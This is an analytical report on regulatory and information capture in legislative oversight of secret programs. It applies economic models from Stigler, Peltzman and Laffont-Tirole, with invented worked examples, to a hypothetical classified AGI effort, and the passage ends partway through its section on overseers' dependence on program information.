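# Regulatory and Cultural Capture in the Oversight of Secret Programs

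## What capture means and how secret programs are overseen

Regulatory capture occurs when public oversight shifts toward the interests of the people being overseen. Economists, lawyers and political scientists developed the idea to explain why government agencies so often seemed to side with the railroads, airlines or banks they regulated. A similar question is why legislators appointed to check a government's secret programs might end up promoting them. These legislators work in small groups, on behalf of a public that may not know the programs exist.

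The United States has two long records of legislators overseeing secret programs. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw nuclear weapons and nuclear power from 1946 to 1977, and the Senate and House intelligence committees date from 1976 and 1977. A classified AGI effort would be a government-run or government-directed project, with its main facts kept secret, to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. There is no public record of how legislators have overseen such a project, so this report can only reason about how they might. However, the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, already calls for classified testing of AI models' cyber capabilities.

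### From the railroads to Stigler

In December 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become attorney general, wrote to the railroad president Charles Perkins to talk him out of seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. The act had created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) five years earlier to regulate the railroads. Olney advised Perkins "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". He reasoned that the commission met the popular demand for supervision while barely supervising the railroads, and that it would increasingly adopt their point of view as it got older.

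Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the ICC. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it shows only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted the commission would come to side with the railroads, not that it did. Novak (2014), in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, dates the capture thesis to the years just after the Second World War, but Woodrow Wilson was already remarking on the problem in 1911.

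In *The Marasmus of the ICC*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1952) argued that an agency depends on political support and has to find new supporters when the old ones drift away, so an industry can win over its regulator without bribes. Farmers and commercial shippers had pushed for the 1887 act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, and they backed the commission for three decades against the railroads and the courts. By the First World War, it had ended the worst discriminatory pricing. Satisfied shippers then lost interest, farmers lost political weight as the cities grew, and the railroads decided that they could live with regulation. The commission turned to the railroads for support. Huntington's evidence includes the railroads' effusive praise and the commission's treatment of coastal shipping after 1945. In March 1946, two maritime agencies asked the commission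 to investigate the rates that railroads charged where they competed with ships. The commission took nine months to begin, opened five major investigations, and gave the shipping lines almost nothing.

Marver Bernstein, another political scientist, described the same drift in 1955 as a life cycle in which commissions pass from gestation through youth and maturity to a feeble old age. Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, objects that this makes capture sound like ageing, when the word implies a conflict that the regulated firms have won. Posner also does not count as capture any regulation that the legislature meant from the start to serve the industry. This matters for secret programs because a legislature may create an overseer partly to help the program along. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, the theory that industries acquire regulation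 much as they might buy any other product. His article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

### A definition, with degrees

When Carpenter and Moss took up the term "capture", it was already being used for corruption, ordinary influence and plain regulatory failure. For them, capture is a process, or its result, in which an industry steers the rules it lives under, or their enforcement, toward its own interests at the public's expense. This has to happen "consistently or repeatedly", and the industry has to bring it about on purpose and by its own efforts. A single favour does not meet this definition. An industry's success under its regulator is not enough either, because it could come from luck, a mistake, or rules that also serve everyone else. Capture can work through almost any means,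 including implicit bribes, threats of retaliation, and the shared outlook that the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture.

Capture can also be weak or strong. Under weak capture, special interests have made regulation worse than it could be, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the arrangement or replace it wholesale. Moss and Carpenter formalize this distinction in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same volume. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss due to capture, and η the smallest net benefit that makes the policy worth having. Without capture, the policy is worthwhile if B − K is at least η. Capture is strong when B − K − C is less than η, or equivalently when C exceeds B − K − η. With benefits of 10, costs of 4 and a threshold of 1, capture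 is strong when the loss exceeds 5. The same loss can therefore count as weak capture of a very valuable regulation and strong capture of a marginal one. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare.

Earlier writers mostly feared that firms would use rules to shut out rivals. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture," in which firms get rules or their enforcement weakened below what the law intended or the public interest would recommend. They think this has been the more common worry in recent decades. It is also the closer analogy for secret programs, where the danger is mostly that overseers will stop asking certain questions and never impose certain conditions.

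### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss ask three things of anyone who claims that capture has occurred:

- a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning a stated account of what would serve the public that evidence or argument could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from the public interest, so described, and toward the special interest
- action and intent by that interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

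Such strictness is needed because every policy benefits somebody, so looking for winners can easily lead to a mistaken finding of capture. In 1927, for example, the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's critical review of the Carpenter and Moss volume, recounts what David Moss and Jonathan Decker found when they re-examined the record. Engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose more of the usable spectrum. Broadcasters were split, and some of them were the strongest supporters of expansion. Established stations may well have gained from the decision, but that was the only evidence for capture.

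Wallach objects that perhaps no case meets the standard without dispute. Carpenter and Moss come close to conceding this. Their best American candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into air transport, but even there they call the proof of effective industry intent elusive. They also accept that a test of intent will miss some real capture, but judge that false diagnoses are the bigger problem at present. They hold cultural capture to the same test, although an overseer who has absorbed an industry's outlook may not know it. Kwak himself allows that his version of cultural capture may not pass.

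Capture is harder to prove in secret programs because the memoranda that would reveal program officials' intent toward their overseers are likely to be secret and may not surface for decades, if ever. A failure to prove capture is therefore weaker evidence that it is absent than it would be for an airline regulator, whose hearings and correspondence are much easier to obtain.

### Oversight behind closed doors

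Classification is the official labelling of information whose release could harm national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress*, updated in May 2026, describes three levels in the American system. Release of Confidential information would cause "damage", release of Secret information "serious damage", and release of Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". The agency where the information originates chooses the level, so in practice the agency that runs a secret program usually decides how secret it is.

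A security clearance is official permission to see classified information up to a given level. Congressional staff generally need one and must also sign a nondisclosure agreement. Each Representative may have no more than two cleared personal staff. Senators have the same basic limit, but those on certain committees may have a third, and the limit can be waived. House personal staff cannot get access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, a specially restricted category that covers much intelligence material. Members of the House, unlike senators, swear an oath not to disclose classified information.

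Legislators discuss this material in closed session, often without most of their colleagues. A Representative who does not sit on the House intelligence committee may ask to attend a closed hearing or read the committee's files. The committee can refuse, offer a briefing instead, or grant partial or full access, and it decides whether the visitor may take notes or bring cleared staff. The executive branch can ask for limits on nonmembers' access, which gives it some say in who oversees it. For certain covert operations, access is limited to the "Gang of Eight", which consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

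A cleared committee is a small group of legislators and staff who may see classified information about a program and who work mostly in closed session. It seldom has sole oversight. The Congressional Research Service's 2018 report *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* lists the Armed Services, Appropriations, Judiciary, Homeland Security and foreign affairs committees as sharing jurisdiction over intelligence. House Armed Services is more open with its files than the intelligence committee, since its rules allow access to any Representative who asks and has a need to know.

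Moss and Carpenter describe the defences that seem to limit capture in open government, and secrecy weakens nearly all of them. One of these defences is press coverage. Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, over the chemical industry's vehement objections, after the contamination at Love Canal became national news, and mine safety regulators grow more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. Reporters cannot cover a program they have never heard of, so they depend on leaks, which an overseer cannot count on. Leaks did lead to press reports in 1974 of domestic surveillance by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and Congress responded by opening the two investigations from which the present intelligence committees grew.

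Courts can strike down a captured decision, but only after someone with standing, roughly a recognised legal injury, brings a case, and people who don't know that a program has harmed them will not sue. Ordinary agencies must publish proposed rules and take comments from anyone, while a classified program has no such public file. Academic advisers and rival interests can test an industry's claims about its own technology, but experts on a secret technology first need access to it, which the executive branch largely controls. Political scientists call the reporters, rivals, litigants and insiders who can raise complaints in these ways "fire alarms". A committee cleared to oversee secret programs has to work without most of them.

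Moss and Carpenter concluded that strong capture is rare by studying agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Transportation, which face scrutiny through the press, the courts and public comments. That conclusion does not carry over to a committee without such scrutiny. But the lack of scrutiny is not evidence of capture, since an overseer whom nobody watches may still do the job well.

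### Moving the definition from an industry to a program

Carpenter and Moss allow that "interest" could replace "industry" in their definition of capture, which they say covers legislatures as well as agencies. Applied to secret programs, capture means that the program, through its own efforts, repeatedly turns oversight away from the public interest and toward its own. Here "the program" means the secret activity itself, the agency that runs it, and its contractors. Capture would have to show in how the committee votes money, writes law, asks questions, and gives or withholds approval, since the committee does not issue licences or set prices.

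The concept of capture fits secret programs imperfectly. The substitutes that Carpenter and Moss have in mind are labour unions and activist groups, whereas a secret program is part of the government. Baxter's *Understanding Regulatory Capture* (2012) discusses a milder form of this problem with large banks, which carry out monetary policy and help to finance the public debt. Capture presupposes a private interest that wins and a separate public interest that loses. Baxter argues that where the overseen body performs public functions, some capture is inevitable and a certain amount may even be desirable, because supervision depends on constant contact and shared expertise. He would rather ask whether one party's influence has become unbalanced. That adjustment is sensible for secret programs but should not go too far, because an agency has its own interests in a larger budget, more discretion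 and avoiding embarrassment, and its contractors have ordinary commercial interests.

A harder problem is that the public interest includes the program's success. The 2018 Congressional Research Service report describes several views of what an intelligence committee is for. On one view, its main duty is to provide the authority and direction the agencies need to keep improving their performance. On others, it exists to check the executive branch or the agencies themselves. A member who fights for a bigger program budget is doing the job on the first view, but may be neglecting it if the committee's purpose is to check the agencies.

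In *The Regulatory Process*, written in the early 1960s, Bernstein doubted that anyone could clearly separate regulating an activity from promoting it. One of his examples was the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of American nuclear development. When regulation is meant to ensure safety, he thought, the agency's idea of the public interest is close to the firm's own interest, because no firm wants to build an unsafe reactor. He added that the distinction is even harder to draw when the technology is untested and changing fast. But even when everyone wants to avoid an accident, they may disagree about how much delay and expense to accept to prevent one, and a program with a deadline is likely to accept less than its neighbours would.

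A usable model of the public interest in a secret program therefore has to include both the program's success and the conditions under which the public would want it to succeed. The purposes in the 2018 report suggest, roughly, that the program should obey the law, respect civil liberties, and spend its money on identifiable national security aims. For oversight to work at all, it also seems necessary that the program tell its overseers the truth and that somebody weigh its dangers to outsiders. This list is defeasible because people can argue with it. Capture would then look like a committee giving up one condition after another as each becomes inconvenient for the program, and doing so because of something the program did.

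### Captured overseers and champions

A champion is an overseer who promotes and defends the program, whether because of capture or for another reason. A legislator may have asked for the committee seat because they had long been enthusiastic about the program, may be backing a president of the same party, may represent voters who want the program, or may have examined the evidence closely and found it convincing. Under Posner's exclusion, a committee that builds up the program on the legislature's instructions is not captured by doing so.

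Documented misconduct does not by itself prove capture. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, had documented cases of bribery and excessive gifts. But Christopher Carrigan's study of the agency, as Wallach summarises it, found that a broad public consensus supported its preference for production, so the industry's favours were not needed to explain the policy. Wallach similarly criticises research that infers capture from an industry's steady success in shaping rules, because the data would look the same if business were "winning arguments legitimately".

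Knowing when an overseer began to favour the program helps to separate the cases. An overseer who arrived as an enthusiast and stayed one has not shifted, so the second part of the standard of proof is not met for that person. It may still be met for the committee if the program helped choose its members. An overseer who arrived sceptical and came to support the program after a year of briefings is harder to judge. If the briefings were candid, the overseer was persuaded, and there may be nothing wrong with that. If the program left out the bad news, there was both a shift and an effort by the program to produce it.

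An overseer can also be captured without championing the program, and this is harder to notice, especially in a closed committee, where there may be no occasion to speak in its favor. The overseer only has to stop asking for documents and approve the budget each year. In 1892, Olney did not ask for the commission's praise and was content with supervision that was "almost entirely nominal."

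## Economic capture: what an overseer gains by silence

An overseer's silence is valuable to a program. Economists who study economic capture, which works through material or career rewards and penalties, have tried to work out when an overseer would gain by keeping quiet.

### Policy as something an industry buys

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, began with the power to coerce, which the state shares with no citizen. A government can tax, shut new firms out of a market or fix a price. These powers are worth money to an industry, so Stigler expected industries to seek them. He thought they would mainly want cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. Cash subsidies have a drawback, because new firms will enter the industry to collect a share.

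One of Stigler's examples was oil import quotas, which cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. He put the equivalent cash subsidy at $2.5 billion, but existing refiners would have had to share a subsidy with newcomers. The official reason for the quotas was national defense, since the country would need its own oil in a war. Stigler answered that a tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply, because the Treasury would have kept the profits. Comparing a policy with its alternatives is a good way to test a national-security justification, but people outside a secret program usually don't know what the policy costs or what the alternatives were.

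A policy can survive even if it costs voters more than it gives the industry. Stigler's explanation starts from how the gains and losses are distributed. Suppose a policy takes $10 a year from each of 200 million people and gives $1 billion to five companies. The public loses $2 billion, but no one person loses enough to make it worth learning about the policy and fighting it. Each company gains $200 million and can easily afford lobbyists.

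The difficulty of organizing widens the gap, because everyone in a group is tempted to let the others do the work, and five companies can agree to share an expense far more easily than 200 million people can. Stigler admitted that economics had no satisfactory theory of how groups organize. He suggested, only as a plausible conjecture, that a more concentrated industry can invest more in getting the laws it wants.

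The industry then goes to the seller, which for Stigler was a political party, and offers "votes and resources" in return. The resources might be campaign contributions, a businessman's time as a fund-raiser, or jobs for party workers. If a legislator turns down ten large industries, those industries will work to elect someone more obliging, and the people the legislator protected may never notice.

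Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were better, and where railroads mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and therefore competed with the railroads, but 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one. In his second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbering, more than half of the statistical relationships were not significant, and he conceded that the results were not robust.

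Unlike a railroad, an agency that runs a secret program mostly wants its overseers to give it money, legal authority and freedom from interference. But the gains are at least as concentrated as the railroads' were, because they go to one agency and a limited number of contractors. These contractors must have cleared staff and secure buildings, which can also keep out rivals, much as a licence would. The losses are spread over taxpayers and anyone the program endangers or spies on.

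### Losers who do not know they are losing

In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman wrote down the votes that an official gains by favouring one group at everyone else's expense:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

M is the net gain in votes. N is the number of potential voters and n is the number who benefit, so N − n is the number who lose. The term f is the probability that someone who benefits will support the official, and h is the probability that someone who loses will oppose the official. In Peltzman's account, a bigger transfer raises h by provoking more opposition, so officials usually stop before the favoured group has everything it wants. This made the theory less one-sided than Stigler's, since a well-organized industry might get only part of what it asked for.

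Whether M is positive or negative can depend on h. In an invented example, there are a million voters, 10,000 of whom benefit, and f is 0.5, so the official gains 5,000 votes from the winners. If 1 in 100 of the losers votes against the official, the official loses 9,900 votes and M is −4,900. If 1 in 1,000 does, the official loses 990 votes and M is +4,010.

People cannot vote against a loss they do not know about. As secrecy drives h toward zero, the second term of the expression disappears and M approaches n·f, which is positive however large the loss. The restraint Peltzman described then no longer limits the official. This effect lasts only as long as the secrecy does, so a legislator who expects the program to leak before the next election must still account for a value close to the ordinary h.

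Secrecy also lowers f. Workers at a secret plant may not know which legislator protected its budget, and the legislator cannot campaign on it. If f fell to 0.05 in the example and h to zero, the official would gain 500 votes out of a million. Peltzman's expression therefore predicts that overseers of a secret program lose few votes and gain few by helping it, which fits voters' general indifference to intelligence oversight. If overseers gain much by siding with the program, the gain has to come from something other than votes.

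### An overseer who can hide evidence

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) studied three-level organizations, in which a supervisor watches an agent's work on behalf of a principal. His examples include a department of defense watching a contractor for the government, and a representative watching a regulated firm for voters. A supervisor who receives only a flat salary has no reason to lie, so the principal can learn everything the supervisor learns. But if the agent can reward the supervisor in ways the principal cannot see, the two do best by agreeing on a flattering report and sharing the proceeds. In Tirole's most extreme case, the reports become worthless and the principal would be better off without a supervisor.

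That case assumes that the supervisor can forge evidence. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, assumed instead that an overseer can hide evidence but cannot invent it. In their model, a regulated firm knows whether its costs are low or high. The agency overseeing it sometimes finds proof of those costs and sometimes finds nothing. When the agency finds proof, it can show it to Congress or pretend that the search failed.

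Only a low-cost firm has something to hide. As long as Congress is unsure of the firm's costs, it has to pay enough to cover the higher costs, and a low-cost firm keeps the difference. If a job really costs $80 million and Congress has to allow for a cost of $100 million, the agency's silence could be worth up to $20 million to the firm. In a secret program, silence might also hide a missed deadline, a failed test or an operation of doubtful legality.

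The model fits a cleared committee well. Laffont and Tirole remark that their "agency" could represent a government agency together with the congressional committee that oversees it, and their "Congress" the rest of the legislature. It is simpler here to treat the committee alone as the overseer, the program as the firm, and the rest of Congress and the public as the principal.

Laffont and Tirole find that the overseer will report the evidence if

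(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ

The overseer receives s₁ after revealing the proof and s₀ after claiming to have found nothing. The firm gains Φ from the overseer's silence. It must spend 1 + λ dollars to deliver something the overseer values at one dollar, so λ measures the waste in paying the overseer. The waste comes partly from the legal risk of bribery, and partly from overseers preferring cash to dinners or feeling uneasy about betraying a public duty.

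Let r be the overseer's reward for reporting, s₁ − s₀. Let G be the program's gain from silence, Φ. And let t be the value that reaches the overseer for each dollar the program spends, 1/(1 + λ). Dividing both sides by 1 + λ gives

r ≥ t·G

The right-hand side, t·G, is the most the program could offer, because it is what the overseer would receive if the program spent its whole gain on the overseer. When the reward for honesty is at least that large, the program cannot profitably buy silence.

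In this model, people who would benefit from the truth coming out have no influence, because the overseer can sell only silence and they do not want to buy it. Groups that want silence for different reasons reinforce one another. Laffont and Tirole give the example of a firm that wants to hide its low costs and local residents who want less production and therefore less pollution. Both benefit when Congress is ignorant, so their pressures add up. In a secret program, an agency, its main contractor and the White House might all prefer that nobody hear about a failed test.

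Laffont and Tirole assume in their model that Congress wants the best for society, which they call an oversimplification. They also assume that Congress can observe the firm's costs and output, but most members may see neither for a secret program. Carpenter and Moss object that later models of this kind lack empirical tests and apply poorly to the kinds of capture that matter most for public policy. The condition is best used to work out which way a change in the rules would push an overseer, and it cannot be used to estimate how many overseers are captured.

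### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that under open oversight, an overseer's silence is worth 100 to the program, and 30 cents of every dollar the program spends to secure that silence reaches the overseer. Suppose also that an overseer who exposes a problem gains 40 in headlines, votes and standing. The program can offer at most 0.3 × 100, or 30, which is less than 40, so the overseer does better by reporting.

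Now suppose that the oversight is secret. The reward for reporting drops to 5, because the overseer cannot tell reporters or voters and may be able to tell only a few colleagues. Meanwhile, t rises to 0.5, because no reporter or rival is looking for favours and the program can deliver them in the course of ordinary business. The program can now offer 50 against a reward of 5, so the overseer stays silent. In this example, either change alone would have been enough, because the new offer of 50 exceeds the old reward of 40 and the old offer of 30 exceeds the new reward of 5.

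Secrecy also makes silence much cheaper to buy. To compensate an overseer for a lost reward of r, the program has to spend r/t. Under open oversight that is 40/0.3, or about 133, which is more than the program stands to gain. Under secret oversight it is 5/0.5, or 10. A program might spend that much on site visits and attentive staff work without anyone involved thinking of it as payment.

One remedy would be to give overseers public credit when the records are declassified. Suppose this credit will be worth 52 in ten years. An overseer who discounts the future at 10 percent a year values it at about 20 today, and one who expects to have retired or died by then may value it at less. A reward of 20 is four times as large as 5 but still well short of 50. For the remedy to work with G at 100, t would have to fall to 0.2, or t could stay at 0.5 if the program had only 40 to gain from silence.

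| Invented case | G | t | Most the program can offer (t·G) | Reward for reporting (r) | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open oversight | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 40 | reports |
| Secret oversight | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 5 | stays silent |
| Secret, with credit at declassification | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 20 | stays silent |
| Same credit, favours harder to deliver | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 20 | reports |
| Same credit, less to hide | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 | reports |

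Secrecy may raise t, but this is only a guess. For example, a program might find it harder to reward an overseer if security officers review the overseer's finances. The claim that secrecy lowers r is easier to defend, because most of what a legislator gains by exposing a scandal depends on other people hearing about it.

### What a secret program can offer

Laffont and Tirole thought outright bribes were possible but uncommon, and most of the rewards they list are legal. Contracts are the most obvious reward for a legislator. An industry's employees and suppliers vote and lobby, as do people who live near its plants. Voters notice a large employer in the district even if they don't know what it makes.

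Campaign money comes from contractors, since an agency cannot make donations. Laffont and Tirole cite a 1981 study by Adams that lists defense contractors' contributions to members of the armed services and defense appropriations committees. *Communication Policy Reform, Interest Groups, and Legislative Capture* calls it naive to picture a well-meaning legislature struggling with captured agencies. On this account, agencies mostly try to please their committees, while committee chairs trade a seat at the negotiating table for help with expensive campaigns. If that is right, Congress may not want the overseer's evidence. A classified AGI effort could add AI companies' money to that of traditional contractors.

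An industry can also pay its overseers by giving them ordinary business. Stigler suspected this was why so many politicians were lawyers. Everyone needs a lawyer, so an industry can reward a congressman by hiring his law firm, but it would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor.

Later jobs probably matter more to committee staff, who have cleared expertise that contractors want. J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense whom Laffont and Tirole quote, described how this worked for military officers who managed contracts. An officer who was too hard on a contractor might damage his chances of a second career. Industry offered positions to officers who had "demonstrated their appreciation for industry's particular problems". Nobody has to make a promise, because officers can see where their predecessors went. (The same moves between government and industry can also change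 which group an overseer identifies with.)

Access is the reward that a secret program controls most completely. Officials can invite a friendly committee chair to see the laboratory, call to warn the chair before bad news arrives, and answer questions quickly. They can give an unfriendly chair late and thin briefings. Laffont and Tirole also mention that an industry can reward its overseers by not criticizing them in public. A program's officials can similarly reward a committee that gives them no trouble by never complaining about it to the president or the party leaders.

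Researchers disagree about how much effect rewards like these have. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) calls the evidence of political distortions "overwhelming" but rejects the conclusion that regulation always does more harm than good. In *Corralling Capture*, the law professor David Freeman Engstrom finds hardly any solid evidence that material capture exists. He points out that scattered groups such as consumers often do well and that concentrated industries sometimes lose spectacularly.

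Engstrom's scepticism is a serious problem for capture theory in open government, but less of one for secret programs. He notes that classic capture depends on the public being unable to trace results back to the agency's decisions. He worries more about small, obscure decisions than about formal rules, and especially about decisions not to enforce the law. One of his examples is the Justice Department's choice of which whistleblowers' fraud suits to join. Until he built the first large dataset of these cases, even Congress had no overall picture of what the department was doing. It is even harder to see when a cleared committee decides to accept an explanation or drop a line of questioning.

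A lack of visible payments is also weak evidence that capture does no harm. In Laffont and Tirole's model, nobody pays bribes because Congress anticipates them and changes its policies to make them unprofitable. The possibility of capture still does harm, because those policies are worse than the ones Congress would otherwise have chosen.

### Do closed doors keep the buyers out?

One respectable argument for secrecy is that it protects legislators from special interests. A lobbyist who pays for a vote wants to know how the legislator voted. If the vote is secret, the legislator can accept the contribution, vote the other way and lie about it, so lobbyists who expect this will not pay.

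In *Foreign Affairs*, D'Angelo and Ranalli discuss the reforms that opened congressional committees to outsiders some fifty years earlier. They argue that corporations, other special interests and foreign governments followed the thousands of votes taken each session, while the public did not. Members also lost the privacy in which they had compromised with opponents.

In a formal model by Felgenhauer (2003), members of an open committee can collect a reward for voting against their own judgement even when their votes do not change the result. Adding members makes this worse because each vote is less likely to be decisive, so an insincere vote is less likely to prevent the outcome the member wants. In some cases, a larger committee makes better decisions only if it meets in private.

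Openness can do harm even when nobody is lobbying. The political scientist David Stasavage argues that representatives who bargain in public are tempted to take uncompromising positions to impress their constituents. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between seeing the consequences of an expert's action and seeing the action itself. When the action is visible, an expert who wants to look able may ignore useful private information and do what people expect an able expert to do. This makes the decision more likely to be wrong and able experts harder to identify.

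These arguments are good reasons to let legislators deliberate privately, but they do not transfer easily to a cleared committee, because the program's officials are in the room. They give the briefings, hear the questions and learn what money and conditions the committee has approved, so they can often tell whether it has been helpful. Closed sessions may prevent a company without clearance from checking what its favors to members achieved. The program's officials have the most at stake and can still check, and they now have fewer competitors for influence. D'Angelo and Ranalli themselves include members of the executive branch among the people who learned to watch congressional votes.

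Prat's distinction between seeing actions and seeing their consequences also raises a problem for the oversight of secret programs. The members of a cleared committee and the program's officials can see what each member does, but they may not find out for years whether the program worked or whom it harmed. Prat expects conformity under roughly these conditions. A member with private doubts might approve a project because that is what people expect of a sensible, responsible member.

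Secrecy could still help if it kept information from the program. Members could discuss their conclusions and vote without program officials present, and keep individual votes from them. This would give members some protection, although on a committee of a dozen or so people, officials could probably guess who had caused trouble. Minaudier argues in *The Value of Confidential Policy Information* that policymakers can extract evidence from interest groups by keeping their own information confidential, because a lobbyist who does not know what a policymaker has already learned has more reason to produce evidence. A cleared committee could use the same tactic if it had its own sources, but not if everything it knew came from the program.

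### Changing the terms

Stigler compared criticizing the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railroads to criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries. To get a different commission, he wrote, reformers would have to change its political support and reward commissioners "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". In the condition r ≥ t·G, that means raising r or lowering t. Laffont and Tirole's analysis adds the option of lowering G.

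Raising r requires someone to learn about good oversight soon enough to reward it. A small panel of cleared legislators from outside the committee could review the committee's work every year and advise party leaders on which members deserve promotion. This would reward overseers sooner than declassification would. It might also encourage them to exaggerate minor problems, a risk the model leaves out because its overseer cannot invent evidence.

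Bans on gifts and on later employment would lower t. Laffont and Tirole warn that employment bans are costly where managerial expertise is scarce, and it is probably even scarcer among people with the right clearances. Rotating overseers is another possibility. Tirole argued that long relationships help a supervisor and an agent keep a secret bargain, and he thought this might explain why organizations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. But a committee that keeps replacing its experienced members will understand the program less well and need more help from the program's officials.

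Tirole also expected organizations to protect themselves by relying on impersonal rules. A law could require the program to report specified events, such as a serious accident or a large cost overrun, to several committees so that no single overseer could suppress the information. Such rules work best for events that legislators can describe in advance.

Lowering G means giving the program less to hide. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress lowers G by tying payment more closely to a firm's actual costs. The firm keeps less of any saving, so it gains less by concealing how cheaply it could work, but it also has less reason to economize. For a secret program, Congress might promise not to cancel a project over the first honestly reported failure. In the worked example, a promise that reduced G from 100 to 40 would be just enough to make the delayed credit effective, but officials would have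 less to fear from failing.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed "tripartism", which adds a public interest group as a second overseer alongside the regulator. The group gets all the information that the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same power to sue or prosecute as the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite knew that the firm might try to capture the group as well, so they wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role.

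In the model, the program then has to pay both parties to stay silent, since either could reveal the evidence. If the committee's silence costs 10, as before, and the third party has a reward for reporting of 30 and a t of 0.3, the third party's silence costs 100 and the total is 110. That is more than the 100 the program would gain, so the program does better to let the evidence come out.

A version for secret programs would need people with clearances and full access to the program's records, including raw test results and internal dissent as well as briefings. The program could not be allowed to choose, pay or later hire these people, or to revoke their clearances. They would also need a substitute for the power to sue in open court, such as the right to bring a complaint before a closed session of the whole chamber, with funding for the disputed activity frozen until members voted.

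Competition between groups would be harder to replace. Representatives who had signed nondisclosure agreements could not tell their group's supporters what they had found, so the supporters could not judge their work. The third party's reward for reporting might then collapse just as the committee's did. With an r of 3 and a t of 0.5, the third party's silence would cost 6, and the program could buy silence from both for 16. The third party would therefore need an audience that was cleared to hear its complaints, did not depend on the program, and had its own reasons to reward the people who brought them.

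## Dependence on the program for information

In Laffont and Tirole's model, an overseer finds something damaging and then decides whether to report it. If program officials control what the overseer finds, they don't need to buy the overseer's silence. Information capture is capture through the overseer's dependence on what officials choose to disclose, and it can happen to people who would never accept a favour. Officials can cause it by giving the overseer more material than anyone could review, or by being the only source of information.

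### Too much to read

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) studied how companies flood American environmental regulators with information. An agency that proposes a rule has to consider every comment it receives, and the law does not limit how long or technical the comments can be. A company with money can therefore keep sending letters, data, petitions and notices of appeal for as long as the agency works on the rule. Each document takes up the time of agency staff and of environmental groups that want to check the company's claims. Some of these groups run out of money and drop out, and a company that can exhaust both them and the agency doesn't have to win the argument.

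Wagner blames "filter failure", meaning that nobody makes those who send information to agencies sort and shorten it. Appeal courts limit the length of briefs, and trial judges can refuse evidence that would waste the jury's time, but agencies have no such protection. She argues that information capture can overcome even officials who are determined to resist it, and can happen when nobody is trying to manipulate them.

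Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent. An overseer overwhelmed by paperwork that a program supplies in good faith is therefore dependent but not captured, although the public may be served just as badly.

A cleared committee usually has no rival groups for the program to exhaust, but its staff is small, and the law does nothing to discourage agencies from overloading it with information. The Congressional Research Service traces the intelligence agencies' duty to keep the House and Senate committees "fully and currently informed" to a 1978 executive order, which Congress soon turned into a statute. The phrase sets a minimum but no maximum, so an agency might comply by sending a thousand pages with the bad news buried deep inside. In its *Additional Prehearing Questions for John Dever* (2025), the Senate Intelligence Committee first asked the nominee for general counsel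 of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence what would count as "meaningful compliance" with this duty.

### A single source of facts

Mary Sturtevant, a former CIA analyst, was reviewing the CIA's budget as a member of the Senate intelligence committee's budget staff when she wrote *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence: One Perspective* (1992). She explained that secrecy made the staff "especially reliant on information provided by the very Community we hope to oversee". Few people with lawful access to a program wanted to give the committees information about it.

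She counted about a dozen full-time budget staff across the intelligence authorization and appropriations committees of both chambers, reviewing the work of tens of thousands of people on programs worth billions of dollars. The staff could normally look at a program only once a year, through a briefing, a budget book or written questions to the agency, and they made up their minds quickly. Agencies presented their budgets in a way that drew most of the attention to new projects. The great majority of programs were continuing ones, which "go unscrutinized". A problem that grew slowly in an established program could go unnoticed for years without anyone lying about it.

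Senators in turn depended on the staff. They could read classified documents only in the committee's rooms, or in their own offices with a security officer present, and they often received hurried spoken briefings without taking notes. A handful of staff therefore wrote most of the detailed recommendations that senators voted on. Critics cited in Talking Points Memo's *Secrecy Much* complain that members often cannot bring their more technically knowledgeable staff to classified briefings, and that oversight becomes "more nominal than real".

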